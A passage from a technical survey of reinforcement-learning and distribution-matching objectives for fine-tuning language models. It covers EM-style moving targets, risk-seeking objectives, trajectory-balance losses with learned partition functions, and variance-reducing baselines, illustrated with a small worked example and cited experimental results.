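| Reviews with a given sentiment | 0.55, 0.47 | 0.72, 0.57 | 1.04, 0.87 |
| Filling in missing text | 23.93, 8.87 | 13.27, 4.90 | 19.37, 14.07 |

On toxic stories, PPO had the lowest reverse KL, which it minimises, while DPG beat PPO on forward KL, which DPG minimises. On the other two tasks, DPG had lower KL than PPO in both directions, though PPO's results on sentiment varied a lot between runs. The divergence a method minimises therefore doesn't reliably predict which divergence ends up small. Contrastive twists were best on sentiment but did much worse than DPG at filling in missing text, where they had to work for many different endings.

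### A target that moves with the policy

Some methods with nearly the same update have a completely different end point. They maximise

log E_π[exp(r(x)/β)],

which has the form of the evidence for optimality, but with the current policy as the prior instead of the base model. The standard way to maximise such a quantity is expectation-maximisation (EM). Starting from a policy π_k, each round has two steps. The expectation step forms the posterior q_k(x), proportional to π_k(x)·exp(r(x)/β). The maximisation step fits the next policy to q_k by maximum likelihood. No round can lower the objective if both steps are exact.

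In code, this is a small change from DPG that drops the correction log π0(x) − log π(x) from each sample's log-weight, leaving r(x)/β. The correction is zero at π = π0, so the expected first update is the same as DPG's, (−0.237, 0.016, 0.221). If the maximisation step runs to completion, the first round ends exactly at p*.

The second round multiplies by exp(r/β) again. After k rounds the policy is proportional to π0(x)·exp(k·r(x)/β), which is the reward-tilted distribution for temperature β/k. In the example, two rounds give (0.102, 0.245, 0.653), the same as halving β. After five rounds C has a probability of 0.953, and after ten, 0.9985. A higher β slows this collapse onto C by bringing each factor exp(r/β) closer to 1, but no temperature prevents it.

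The expected push on C's logit for three different policies shows how the methods separate.

| Current policy | Policy gradient with penalty | Fixed target p* | Moving target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.180 | 0.221 | 0.221 |
| p* | 0 | 0 | 0.232 |
| C has probability 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.420 | 0.002 |

At p*, the other two methods have an expected update of zero, but the moving target raises the probability of C slightly more than it did at the start. When C is rare, the moving target raises its probability even less than the policy gradient does, because C is still very rare under the posterior of a policy that hardly ever produces it.

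Sampling from the updated policy without correcting for it moves the target. If the samples come from the base model throughout, the weight exp(r(x)/β) is proportional to p*(x)/π0(x), and the target stays at p*. A method that weights samples by a softmax of their rewards may therefore belong to either family, depending on where it gets the samples.

One moving-target method from reinforcement learning is *reward-weighted regression*, which refits the policy to its own actions, weighted by the return they earned. Peters and Schaal introduced it in 2007, building on work by Dayan and Hinton from 1997. Researchers knew that EM methods of this kind improve the policy at every round under certain conditions, but not under what conditions they reach the best policy. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (2021) proved that the method does so for a broad class of problems with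 positive rewards. The gap to the optimum eventually shrinks at least geometrically, as it does in the example, where each round halves B's probability relative to C's. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (2026) adds explicit bounds on the number of rounds. This convergence is useful for maximizing reward, but when the goal is to fit p*, it means that the method passes through p* and continues toward the maximum-reward policy.

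Repeated rounds sharpen the distribution only while the answers it still produces differ in reward. If the weight is one for a correct answer and zero for a wrong one, the first exact round removes the wrong answers and leaves the correct ones in their original proportions. The correct answers all have equal weight, so further rounds change nothing.

### Why critics call the objective risk-seeking

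The average of an exponential depends mostly on the best outcomes. Suppose a model can answer a question safely, for a reward of 0, or run a search that leads to a reward of 2 half the time and −10 the other half. The search has an expected reward of −4. But with β = 1, log E[exp(r)] is about 1.31 for the search and 0 for the safe answer, so the objective favours the search. Changing the −10 to −1,000 has almost no effect on the search's value under this objective. As β grows, β·log E_π[exp(r/β)] approaches the expected reward, and as β goes to zero it approaches the highest reward the policy can obtain.

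*VIREL* (Fellows, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018) makes this criticism of pseudo-likelihood methods, which treat reward times probability as if it were a probability distribution and then apply EM. It connects the problem to the forward KL that many of these methods minimise, not to EM itself, which VIREL also uses but with the reverse KL. It accepts that the direction of the KL does not matter if the policy can represent the optimum exactly, the optimisation finds it and the agent observes everything relevant. Otherwise, large negative rewards have too little influence. In the search example, the model does not control what the search returns, so the policy cannot keep the good half of the outcomes and drop the bad half.

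*Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) treats the same property as an advantage. When a program checks a mathematics answer, an occasional success may be worth pursuing even if most attempts fail. The paper tests the objective on a problem with 100 possible actions, the best of which has reward 1. The policy starts concentrated around an action with reward 0.6. Ordinary policy gradients stayed at 0.6, while the risk-seeking objective reached 1 when the temperature, in the notation used here, was 1/4 or lower.

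Their explanation is that an ordinary policy-gradient step can lower the probability of the best action when another action is also better than average and much more common. For example, if the policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.1, 0.89 and 0.01, one expected step on the reward alone reduces C's probability from 0.0100 to about 0.0096. Jiang and colleagues prove that a low enough temperature always reverses this, but that past some point, lowering it further makes the improvement smaller. Both results concern exact expected updates. With a finite batch, the best action must also appear in the samples.

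### Between expected reward and log-likelihood

For questions with a known answer, the moving-target objective has a simpler form. Let P be the probability that the policy reaches the correct answer, summed over all the reasoning it might write first. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, P is the expected reward. Ordinary policy gradients increase P, while EM increases log P when it uses this reward directly as the weight.

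Lin and Ie (2026), in *How Fast Should a Model Commit to Supervision?*, connect these two objectives with a family of losses based on the Tsallis logarithm, a generalisation of the ordinary logarithm with a parameter q between 0 and 1:

loss_q = (1 − P^(1−q))/(1 − q).

At q = 0 this is 1 − P. As q approaches 1 it becomes −log P. The chain rule gives a simple relation between the gradients:

∇loss_q = P^(−q)·∇(1 − P).

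For a single question, then, every member of the family has the same gradient direction, and q changes only the gradient's length. More importantly, q also changes how much weight questions get relative to each other. Suppose the model answers one question correctly 0.1% of the time and another half the time. Relative to the policy gradient, q = 1 scales up the harder question's weight 500 times as much as the easier one's, and q = 0.75 about 106 times as much. A larger learning rate cannot reproduce this, because it scales both questions equally.

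The multiplier also determines how quickly training gets started. In an idealised model with continuous updates, P grows at a rate proportional to P^(2−q). If P starts at one in a million and the score has constant length one, reaching one half takes about 1,000,000 units of time at q = 0, 2,000 at q = 0.5, 122 at q = 0.75 and 13 at q = 1. Lin and Ie prove that, in general, this time grows like 1/P at q = 0 but only like log(1/P) at q = 1, where P is the starting value.

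The paper's main estimator samples M pieces of reasoning from the policy and computes, for each one, the probability w that the policy would then write the correct answer. It averages w times the joint score of the reasoning and answer, then divides by the q-th power of the average w. At q = 1 this is the self-normalised estimator. The leading bias is of order q/(M·P^q), so it vanishes at q = 0 and is largest where the speed-up is largest. A variant resamples the reasoning in proportion to w, then trains on it as if it were human-written. It has the same leading bias but more variance, and at q = 1 it is an EM update.

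In the experiments, language models were trained on three question-answering datasets without instructions about the task or the answer format, so they started with almost no chance of a correct answer. For the smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B, GRPO and every setting with q of 0.5 or less scored zero on all three datasets. Single-attempt accuracy reached 30.5%, 53.4% and 27.5% with q = 0.75, and 21.9%, 48.7% and 21.6% with q = 1. The run at q = 0 had access to the same computed probabilities and still scored zero, which suggests that the multiplier, rather than the richer signal, caused the improvement. The threshold was higher for the 8B version of the model, which needed q = 0.85.

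A high q also makes the model learn wrong answers faster. If a question's training labels are 70% one answer and 30% another, a model that can represent any split ends at 70/30 with q = 1, at about 84/16 with q = 0.5, and at 100/0 with q = 0. Lin and Ie replaced 20% of the answers in the FinQA dataset with wrong ones. Accuracy fell from 21.9% to 15.6% at q = 1 but only from 30.5% to 29.6% at q = 0.75. Each result with wrong answers added comes from a single training run, so the sizes of the drops are uncertain, but the difference is in the direction the theory predicts.

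## Squared log-ratio losses and the learned partition function

Policy gradients and weighted likelihood both start from a divergence between the policy and the target. Another family of estimators starts from an equation that only the target satisfies. Taking logarithms in the definition of p* gives, for every output x,

log Z + log p*(x) − log π0(x) − r(x)/β = 0.

With the policy π in place of p*, and a trainable number Z_φ in place of the unknown Z, the left-hand side becomes an error:

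Δ(x) = log Z_φ + log π(x) − log π0(x) − r(x)/β.

The loss is ½·Δ(x)², and training adjusts θ and Z_φ to reduce it. If Δ(x) is zero for every output, then Z_φ·π(x) = π0(x)·exp(r(x)/β). Summing both sides over all outputs gives Z_φ = Z, and therefore π = p*. Z differs between prompts, so versions for language models usually compute Z_φ with a small network that takes the prompt as input.

*Trajectory balance* (2022) introduced this loss for generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which build objects such as molecules step by step and are trained to produce each one with probability proportional to its reward. A molecule can be assembled in many orders, so the general loss includes the probability of each route given the finished molecule. Text written from left to right has only one route, so this probability is one. Diffusion language models can reach the same text by many routes. *Beyond Mode-Seeking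 RL* (2026) adapts the loss to these models, using an approximate probability for the whole text and a learned normaliser for each prompt.

### The same expected gradient for every Z_φ

Substituting the definition of p* splits the error into two parts:

Δ(x) = log(π(x)/p*(x)) + log(Z_φ/Z).

Suppose a program samples outputs from π and then treats them as fixed data. Only log π(x) depends on θ, so the gradient of the loss for one output is Δ(x)·∇log π(x). Its average is

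E_π[Δ(x)·∇log π(x)] = E_π[log(π(x)/p*(x))·∇log π(x)] + log(Z_φ/Z)·E_π[∇log π(x)].

The first term on the right is ∇KL(π‖p*), the gradient that the penalised policy gradient follows. The second is zero because the score has zero expectation under the policy. The expected gradient is therefore that of the reverse KL for every value of Z_φ. Whitammer and colleagues proved this for a known Z, and Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) proved it for a learned Z in *FlowRL*.

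A descent step multiplies each score by −Δ(x) = r(x)/β − log(π(x)/π0(x)) − log Z_φ. This is the policy gradient's coefficient minus log Z_φ, so log Z_φ acts as a baseline. At the start of the three-output example, the coefficients for A, B and C are 0, 0.693 and 1.386 if log Z_φ = 0, and −0.642, 0.051 and 0.744 if log Z_φ equals the true log Z, 0.642. The expected update is (−0.243, 0.062, 0.180) in both cases. When π = p* and Z_φ = Z, every coefficient is zero, so an update from any single sample leaves the policy unchanged.

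The derivative of the expected loss with respect to log Z_φ is E_π[Δ(x)] = log Z_φ − J(π)/β. For a given policy, the best log Z_φ is therefore J(π)/β, which equals log Z − KL(π‖p*). In the example, this best value starts at 0.485 and reaches log Z, 0.642, only when the policy reaches p*. The "learned partition function" is thus an estimate of the current penalised reward, and it has to track this reward as the policy improves. Whitammer and colleagues found that a higher learning rate for Z helped, and their grid experiments used 0.1 for Z and 0.001 for the policy.

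### A batch average in place of Z_φ

With several outputs for the same prompt, a program can compute this baseline directly. Let f_i = log π(x_i) − log π0(x_i) − r(x_i)/β for the i-th of N outputs, and let f̄ be their average. The log Z_φ that minimises the batch's total loss is −f̄, and substituting it leaves half the variance of f. Richter, Boustati and colleagues (2020), in *VarGrad*, define the log-variance loss as half the variance of log(π(x)/p*(x)). It does not require Z, because adding a constant does not change a variance. With the usual division by N − 1, its gradient is

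(1/(N−1))·Σ_i (f_i − f̄)·∇log π(x_i).

The estimator is unbiased on-policy even though the average f̄ includes f_i itself. The difference f_i − f̄ is (N−1)/N times the difference between f_i and the average over the other outputs, so the estimator equals one in which each output's baseline comes only from the others. This is RLOO with the KL penalty included in the reward.

If a batch of two contains A and C, the update at the start of the example is (−0.693, 0, 0.693). The update depends only on the difference between the two values of f, and B's logit does not change.

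Fawkes and Hartford (2026), in *f-Trajectory Balance*, identify a version of this loss in the training of the language models Kimi K1.5 and K2. This version uses the mean reward to estimate β·log Z, an estimate that is exact while the current policy equals the one that generated the samples. It also uses that sampling policy in place of π0. If each round's sampling policy becomes the new reference, the target changes, as it does in the expectation-maximisation methods.

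### Samples from another distribution

The squared loss also works as a regression on outputs from any source. If a sampling distribution μ can produce every output, the expected loss is zero only when π = p* and Z_φ = Z. But the gradient is now an average over μ:

E_μ[log(π(x)/p*(x))·∇log π(x)] + log(Z_φ/Z)·E_μ[∇log π(x)].

The first term generally differs from the gradient of the reverse KL, and the second is no longer zero. Suppose the policy is still the base model and the samples come from p*, perhaps approximated by a store of good answers. With the correct Z, the expected update is (−0.249, −0.032, 0.281), which lowers B's logit, whereas the on-policy update would raise it. If log Z_φ is 2 instead of 0.642, the update becomes (0.072, −0.053, −0.019), which raises the worst output's logit and lowers the best output's. If Z_φ were frozen at a wrong value, training would also end at a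 policy other than p*.

Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*, base their method, AGRO, on the same loss. The penalised reward is constant across outputs at p*, so they minimise its variance, subtracting from each output's penalised reward the average over the other outputs for the same prompt. They caution that this average is part of the loss when the samples are off-policy, so dropping it changes the expected gradient. In a small problem where all the data came from the base model, AGRO converged to p*, while a policy gradient without an off-policy correction did not.

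Tang and colleagues also trained an 8B Llama 3 model on the MATH dataset. With fresh samples, the fixed-sampler version of AGRO performed about as well as RLOO with a KL penalty, as expected from their equivalence. When the base model supplied all the training answers, AGRO reached higher peak performance than the penalised policy gradient. However, they warn that learning can become unstable when the data are far off-policy.

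### A low loss with a poor fit

The loss can be small even when the policy is far from the target, if the samples rarely include the outputs on which the policy is wrong. In the three-output example, the base model's on-policy loss is 0.147 with the best Z_φ. If C's probability falls to 0.001, the loss drops to 0.078, even though the reverse KL rises from 0.157 to 0.597. The loss drops because C, despite its very large error, appears in only about one sample in a thousand.

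Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, make this precise. For text, their bound is

KL(π‖p*) + KL(p*‖π) ≤ c·√(2·K·L).

Here L is the expected loss under μ, and c is the sum of |π(x) − p*(x)| over all outputs, which is at most 2. K is the largest value of |π(x) − p*(x)|/(c·μ(x)), so it is large when μ gives little probability to an output on which π and p* differ. For the policy that rarely writes C, K is 500 when μ is the policy itself and about 1.6 when μ is p*.

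Holding the sampler fixed during differentiation prevents the policy from exploiting this gap. Differentiating through the sampler as well gives

∇E_π[½·Δ(x)²] = E_π[Δ(x)·∇log π(x)] + E_π[½·Δ(x)²·∇log π(x)].

The first term corrects errors. Descending along the second makes outputs with large errors less likely, including good outputs that the policy already makes too unlikely. In *Rethinking GFlowNet Training*, Dall'Antonia, Csillag and Mesquita (2026) reverse the sign of the second term and keep it only where Δ(x) is negative, which means the policy gives the output too little probability for the current Z_φ. Reversing it everywhere would create a feedback loop in which outputs that are already too common become more common. They call the method Negative Reinforce Dynamics because it subtracts the REINFORCE term that ordinary minimisation would add.

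When C has probability 0.001 and Z_φ = Z, this raises the coefficient of a sampled C from about 6 to 24. Near the target, the extra term is negligible because it is quadratic in the error. On a grid task with ring-shaped targets, the method reached a final total variation distance of 0.110, compared with 0.639 for trajectory balance. In a search for peptides that a classifier rated likely to be active, the method found 11,637 distinct candidates and trajectory balance found 111 (geometric means over four runs). The experiments did not include language models. Errors in log-probability can be much larger for long texts, and squaring them might make individual updates unstable.

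A second version of AGRO keeps the error-avoiding term with its original sign. For a zero-or-one reward and a policy still equal to π0, its expected update is proportional to (p − ½ + β)·∇p, where p is the probability of a correct answer. With the paper's β of 0.001, this lowers p on any question that the model answers correctly less than 49.9% of the time, because the variance of the reward, p(1−p), shrinks as p approaches either 0 or 1. Even so, this version improved MATH test performance by 7%, against 4% for the other two methods. The improvement may have come from questions that the model already answered correctly more than half the time.

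### Losses for other divergences

Fawkes and Hartford extend the construction to all f-divergences, a family that includes both KL directions. For a divergence that averages f(π(x)/p*(x)) over p*, they choose a loss whose derivative with respect to Δ is f′(exp(Δ)) − f′(1). The loss has the same on-policy gradient as the divergence when Z_φ = Z, and its off-policy minimum is still at p*. For the reverse KL, the loss is again ½·Δ². For the forward KL, it is exp(−Δ) + Δ − 1, and the coefficient in a descent step is p*(x)/π(x) − 1, which is DPG's coefficient with a baseline of one. With this forward KL loss, an error in Z_φ changes the length of the expected on-policy update but not its direction.

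The experiments tested the losses on mathematics problems with Qwen 2.5 models of 3B to 14B parameters and a 7B OLMo 2 model. The training answers came from a policy 50 steps old, and the losses used no clipping or importance weights. In 300-step runs with three seeds each, the choice of divergence controlled a trade-off between reward and entropy. An optimised PPO baseline gave inconsistent results across the models. Small temperatures required a rescaled loss because, at β = 0.005, a reward of one would otherwise produce a factor of exp(200).

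### FlowRL and prompt difficulty

FlowRL trains a three-layer network for Z_φ. To keep gradients manageable for answers of up to 8,192 tokens, Zhu and colleagues divide log π(x) and log π0(x) by the answer's length T before squaring. They also standardise the rewards within each group of eight answers and multiply the loss by a clipped probability ratio to correct for older samples. Removing that correction lowered a 7B model's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 35.6% to 26.7%.

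Dividing the log-ratio by the answer's length T changes the target, because the error is then zero when log(π(x)/π0(x)) = T·(15·r̂(x) − log Z_φ), where r̂ is the standardised reward. A 1,000-token answer thus gets ten times the log-ratio of an equally rewarded 100-token answer, whereas under p* their log-ratios would be equal. *Local Inconsistency Resolution* (2026) divides the squared loss by length instead, which leaves the zero-error solution unchanged.

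Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Normalization*, use Z_φ to choose training questions. They replace π0 with the policy π_old that wrote the current batch. With a zero-or-one reward, the best-fitting Z_φ then satisfies

β·log Z_φ = p_old + β·KL(π_old‖π),

where p_old is the old policy's accuracy on the question. The KL term stayed below 0.004 in their measurements, so β·log Z_φ is nearly the accuracy itself. This works because Z_φ acts as a baseline. At their β of 0.05, the true partition function would give β·log Z values of about 0.97 for a question with 50% accuracy and 0.89 for one with 10%, which barely separates them.

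At each step, the method selects the questions whose predicted accuracy is closest to one half. It also replays correct answers from questions where the prediction was most wrong. Predicting accuracy for all of the roughly 40,000 questions takes 0.11 seconds of a 370-second step with the 7B model. The table gives average percentage accuracy on mathematics benchmarks; the two papers used different benchmark sets.

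| Model and source | PPO | GRPO | FlowRL | Questions chosen with Z_φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Zhu and colleagues | 43.3 | 38.3 | 48.4 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Zhu and colleagues | 32.0 | 32.5 | 35.6 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Kim and colleagues | – | 37.2 | 36.5 | 40.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Kim and colleagues | – | 29.1 | 27.1 | 32.1 |

FlowRL beat GRPO in the paper that introduced it but did worse than GRPO in the later paper, which used mathematics-specialised models, different training questions and a 3,072-token limit. Zhu and colleagues attribute FlowRL's advantage to matching a distribution instead of maximising reward. But with fresh samples, the unmodified squared loss has the same expected gradient as a KL-penalised policy gradient at the same temperature, so the loss alone cannot explain the difference.

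At 7B, choosing questions with Z_φ matched the accuracy of LILO, a method that selects questions after generating four times as many answers. Replay accounted for much of the gain at 1.5B, where average accuracy was 30.2% without it. Kim and colleagues also replaced FlowRL's learned Z_φ with the batch average. That version learned faster and reached higher accuracy than the original, but it cannot predict a question's difficulty before the model answers it.

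## Terms with zero expected gradient and the variance they add

The value of log Z_φ does not change the expected on-policy gradient of the squared loss, but a poor value makes training noisier. The same is true of any constant added to the coefficients of a policy gradient or weighted likelihood estimator. A simple formula gives the amount of noise, and we can use it to find the best constant to subtract.

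### The same average with different noise

An estimator multiplies the score, s(x) = ∇log π(x), by a coefficient a(x). With a constant baseline b, the update from one sample is (a(x) − b)·s(x). If the samples come from the policy π, b·s(x) averages to zero, so the expected update is g = E_π[a(x)·s(x)] for any b.

The baseline can depend on the prompt, on other outputs in the batch or, for a single token's score, on the text before that token. If b is independent of the sampled output x for a given prompt, the average of b·s(x) is the average of b times the average of s(x), and the average of s(x) is zero. According to *Le Critique* (2026), a baseline can also use extra information if that information is independent of the current token, given the text before it. The reference answer to a mathematics question meets this condition, but the final length of the model's answer generally does not,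 because the current token affects it. The most extreme violation of independence is to use the output's own coefficient as the baseline, which makes every update zero.

To measure the noise, define the total variance V(b) as the average squared distance between the one-sample update and g. This equals E_π[(a(x) − b)²·‖s(x)‖²] − ‖g‖², and expanding the square gives

V(b) = V(0) − 2b·E_π[a(x)·‖s(x)‖²] + b²·E_π[‖s(x)‖²].

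Adding a constant c to every coefficient is the same as setting b = −c, so the variance is a quadratic function of c. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) derives the same formula by treating g as a covariance between the reward and the score. Adding a constant to either variable leaves the covariance unchanged but can change the variance of its estimate.

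In the three-output example, the squared lengths of the scores for A, B and C are 0.38, 0.78 and 0.98 when the policy equals the base model. The policy gradient's coefficients are 0, 0.693 and 1.386, and the formula becomes

V(b) ≈ 0.394 − 0.868·b + 0.62·b².

Adding 10 to every reward leaves the target p* and the expected update unchanged, but it raises the variance without a baseline from 0.394 to about 71. Bringing the variance back down by averaging would take about 180 times as many samples.

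### The minimum-variance baseline

Setting the derivative of V(b) to zero gives the best constant:

b* = E_π[a(x)·‖s(x)‖²]/E_π[‖s(x)‖²].

This is an average of the coefficients in which outputs whose score vectors have larger norms count more. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues derive the result and credit it to Weaver and Tao (2001). Because V is a parabola, a positive baseline reduces the variance only if it is less than 2b*.

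In the example, b* is about 0.700 and leaves a variance of 0.090, while the mean coefficient, 0.485, leaves 0.119. *DORA* (2026) writes b* as the mean reward plus a correction for the relationship between reward and squared score length. The correction here is 0.215, positive because C has both the highest reward and the longest score. *DORA* omits the correction because it requires a gradient norm for every sample, which is generally impractical for generated text.

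Most methods therefore use some form of the mean reward. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) justifies this choice by showing that the mean minimises the average squared coefficient. For a reward of zero or one, the mean is the probability p of a correct answer. But the variance of the update also depends on the norm of the score, which can be large even when the coefficient is small.

A problem with one right and one wrong answer, each with its own logit, shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. If the right answer has probability p and reward 1, and the wrong answer has reward 0, the minimum-variance baseline is 1 − p. Both answers then produce the same update, so the variance is zero. At p = 0.9, the variance is 0.0018 with no baseline and 0.115 with the mean reward as the baseline, which is 64 times as much. Subtracting the mean raises the variance because it changes the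 wrong answer's coefficient from 0 to −0.9, and that answer is rare and its score has a large norm. According to Korbak and colleagues, Dayan first observed in 1990, also in a problem with two choices, that the best constant baseline is not the expected reward.

The mean is still a sensible default baseline because it shifts with the rewards. If the same two answers have rewards of 0 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, the variance without a baseline rises to 0.146, while the variance with the mean as the baseline stays at 0.115.

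### Leave-one-out and group means

The true mean is unknown, so methods estimate it from K outputs for the same prompt. The leave-one-out baseline for output i is the average coefficient of the other K − 1 outputs. The outputs are independent, so this baseline does not change the expected update.

Including an output's own coefficient in the average subtracted from it shrinks the expected gradient g. The average over K outputs contains 1/K of that coefficient, so subtracting it removes g/K on average and leaves (1 − 1/K)g. The reduction is 50% for two outputs, 12.5% for eight and 1.6% for 64. The log-variance loss corrects for this by dividing by N − 1 instead of N.

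This is technically bias, but it does not change the direction of the gradient for a prompt. If every prompt has the same number of outputs, a larger learning rate can compensate. Han and Hu conclude that Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, is practically equivalent to RLOO. If K varies, for example because a system discards unfinished outputs, prompts with smaller groups get slightly less weight.

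Leave-one-out adds variance of its own, because an average of a few rewards is a noisy estimate of the mean. The table gives the variances from Han and Hu's formulas at the start of the three-output example.

| Samples per update | No baseline | Leave-one-out | Exact mean | Minimum variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.197 | 0.198 | 0.059 | 0.045 |
| 4 | 0.098 | 0.053 | 0.030 | 0.023 |
| 8 | 0.049 | 0.020 | 0.015 | 0.011 |
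| 64 | 0.0062 | 0.0019 | 0.0019 | 0.0014 |

With two samples, the leave-one-out baseline is no better here than no baseline. It adds variance relative to the exact mean, but this excess shrinks roughly as 1/K², where K is the number of samples, so it hardly matters by 64 samples. The difference in variance between using the exact mean and using the minimum-variance baseline shrinks only as 1/K, the same rate as the variance itself.

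### Longer outputs have longer scores

Han and Hu argue that the mean reward may be far from optimal as a baseline for language models. The inner products of different tokens' scores average to zero, so the expected squared norm of an output's score is the sum of the expected squared norms of its tokens' scores, which tends to grow with the number of tokens. Reward is often correlated with output length too, so the correction term matters.

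Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, estimate score lengths from probabilities the model has already computed. For a token y, the squared length of the score with respect to the logits is

1 − 2π(y) + Σ_v π(v)²,

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. (This formula gives the 0.38, 0.78 and 0.98 above.) A token that the model was nearly certain to choose contributes almost nothing. For each position in the text, the method adds up these values over the tokens so far and uses the totals to weight the rewards in the group average. The resulting baseline differs between positions, and it minimises a tractable substitute for the gradient's variance, not the variance itself. It also includes the output's own reward. Li and colleagues call the resulting bias negligible, but unlike the bias of a plain group mean, it is generally not a constant factor.

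In tests with Qwen3-8B-Base, the competing methods learned for a while and then collapsed as the size of the gradient surged. Training with the token baseline stayed stable, and groups of four outputs matched the performance of groups of 32 while using over 65% fewer tokens.

Another approach uses the actual gradient norms. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) does this without a second backward pass (the computation that produces gradients), because the baseline b enters the update linearly. It keeps separate running sums of reward times score and of the score alone, then combines them after choosing b.

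### Variance at the optimum

Baselines matter most near the target, where the expected update is close to zero but individual updates are still noisy. At π = p*, the policy gradient's coefficient is log Z ≈ 0.642 for every output and the average squared length of the score is 0.654, so the variance of a one-sample update is 0.642² × 0.654 ≈ 0.269. For the forward KL, the normalised coefficient p*(x)/π(x) is 1 for every output, so the variance is 0.654.

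In both cases, all of this variance comes from a constant times the score. Subtracting log Z from the policy gradient's coefficients makes every update exactly zero, and the squared loss does this when Z_φ = Z. Subtracting 1 from the forward KL's coefficients also makes every update exactly zero. The mean, minimum-variance and leave-one-out baselines have the same effect because the coefficients are all equal. But a policy-gradient baseline must average the penalised reward, not the plain reward. The plain reward averages 0.803 under p*, and subtracting that would leave a coefficient of −0.161 and a variance of 0.017.

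Without a baseline, training at a fixed learning rate does not converge to p*. Each sample moves the policy away, and the expected gradient then moves it back. For a small learning rate η and N samples per step, a quadratic approximation around p* gives an average reverse KL of about 0.067·η/N for the policy gradient and 0.163·η/N for the forward-KL estimator. This is consistent with the plateau that Tang and Munos observed. With the right baseline, the noise shrinks along with the remaining error, so the policy can converge at a fixed learning rate.

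This result holds only if the policy can represent p* exactly. Otherwise the coefficients still differ between outputs at the best available policy, so no single constant can cancel them all.

### Sticking the landing

Roeder, Wu and Duvenaud (2017), in *Sticking the Landing*, found the same problem in variational inference, where a trainable distribution q approximates a posterior. For many continuous distributions, applying a differentiable function to random noise produces a sample. Changing the parameters then affects log p − log q both by moving the sample and by changing log q at that sample. Roeder and colleagues call the first effect the path derivative, and the second is minus the score.

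When q equals the posterior, log p − log q is the same everywhere, so the path derivative is zero for every draw. The score is zero only on average, so it still adds variance. Roeder and colleagues therefore dropped the score, which leaves an estimator with no variance at the exact posterior. The change takes one extra instruction, to treat the parameters inside log q as constants, and it improved results for models of the MNIST and Omniglot image datasets.

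Kim, Ma and Gardner (2023) proved in *Linear Convergence of Black-Box Variational Inference* that training with this estimator converges at a geometric rate when the family of distributions contains the posterior. Their bound on the gradient's variance also covers families that do not contain the posterior.

Text is made of discrete tokens, so a program cannot move a sample smoothly in this way, but a baseline can achieve the same effect using only scores. *Control Variate Design for Score-Function Gradient Estimators in Importance-Weighted Variational Inference* (Daudel, Tran and Zhang, 2026) shows that the leave-one-out policy gradient is a limiting case of a family of estimators with zero variance at the posterior.

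Dropping a zero-mean term can also make an estimator noisier. Roeder and colleagues point out that keeping the score term reduces variance when the score is correlated strongly enough with the path derivative, because subtracting it then cancels part of the noise. Removing one copy of the score is optimal when q equals the posterior. When q differs from the posterior, the best multiple can change in size and sign, and estimating it adds noise. Roeder and colleagues removed one copy throughout training.

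In the policy gradient, for example, the full derivative includes the reward-gradient term, which is −s(x) after dividing by β. (Some implementations of a KL penalty produce only this term.) Keeping the term in the full derivative changes the coefficient at p* from log Z to log Z − 1 = −0.358 and reduces the variance from 0.269 to 0.084. The term acts as a baseline of 1, which is closer than 0 to log Z = 0.642. If log Z were less than 1/2, keeping the term would increase the variance. A baseline of log Z gives zero variance at p* for any value of log Z.

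### GDC++: a baseline for distribution matching

Generation with Distributional Control (GDC) is Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman's version of DPG for language models. In 2022, Korbak and colleagues added the baseline Z to GDC and called the result GDC++. Z is the average of DPG's unnormalised weights, so it corresponds to the mean-reward baseline in policy gradients.

The baseline for ordinary reinforcement learning has to follow the policy's average reward as it changes, but Z depends only on the target, so GDC++ can average estimates of it over all of training. In practice, both methods sample from a saved earlier policy q, and GDC++ multiplies the baseline by π(x)/q(x) to keep its expected contribution at zero. After normalisation, the average absolute value of the coefficient is twice the total variation distance between the policy and the target, so the updates get smaller as the fit improves.

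The experiments used GPT-2 small (117 million parameters) and texts of 40 tokens. Six of the ten tasks required every text to have some property: a particular word, a word from a list about science or politics, or a positive or negative sentiment. Two others required a property in a set proportion of texts, such as half of all biographies mentioning women, and the last two combined a proportion with a required topic.

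Korbak and colleagues also ran REINFORCE and KL-control, in the form used by Ziegler and colleagues, on the six tasks with a required property. The table gives the results for the task that requires the word "amazing", which appears in about one in 10,000 of the base model's texts. The target is the base model's distribution restricted to texts that contain the word.

| Method | Texts with the word | Forward KL from target | KL(π‖π0) |
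|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 100% | 134.31 | 78.39 |
| KL-control | 82% | 4.56 | 5.88 |
| GDC | 65% | 2.57 | 5.06 |
| GDC++ | 69% | 2.10 | 4.74 |

REINFORCE always included the word, but its texts were repetitive and far from anything the base model would write. The comparison with KL-control is less informative because KL-control's penalty was adjusted to reach a KL divergence of 6 from the base model. It ended between 5.88 and 6.03 on all six tasks, so the distance it moved mostly reflects that setting. With a finite penalty, KL-control's optimum also differs from the target used to evaluate it.

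Some of the divergence estimates are unreliable too. For the word "WikiLeaks", the reported forward KL for KL-control is 0.00, although 32% of its texts lacked the word. If every text from the target contains the word, the true value is at least −log 0.68 ≈ 0.39.

GDC and GDC++ share a target and differ only in the baseline, so comparing them tests the effect of the baseline. GDC++ stayed closer to the base model on all ten tasks and satisfied the constraints better on seven. The paper reports that GDC++ also had a lower forward KL on all ten tasks, but its full results show this on only nine. On the other task, which combined sports with a balance of pronouns, the forward KL was 0.87 for GDC++ and 0.24 for GDC. Several differences are tiny, such as 1.67 against 1.68 for positive sentiment, and the paper gives no error bars for them. In separate measurements on two tasks, with three random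 seeds each, the baseline lowered the variance of the gradient.

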